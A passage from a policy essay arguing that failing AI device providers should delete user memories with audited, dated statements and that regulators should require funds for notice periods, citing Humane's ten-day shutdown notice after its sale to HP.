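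Then the provider should delete everything and give users some evidence that it has. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues complain that users cannot prove a memory is gone. No certificate can fully solve this, because nobody can show that no copy exists anywhere. But an independent auditor could check the deletion process and the backups, and the provider could then send each user a dated statement of what it erased and what a court order or another law requires it to keep.

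A failing company has little reason to do any of this, and may have no money for it. The law also requires little, at least in the United States, where Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* found no clear rule on how long a company must support a connected device. Regulators could require providers to set aside enough money, while still solvent, to cover the notice and grace periods. Storing text for a few extra months is cheap. HP's deal with Humane was worth $116 million, so lack of money can hardly explain why Humane's customers got only ten days' notice.
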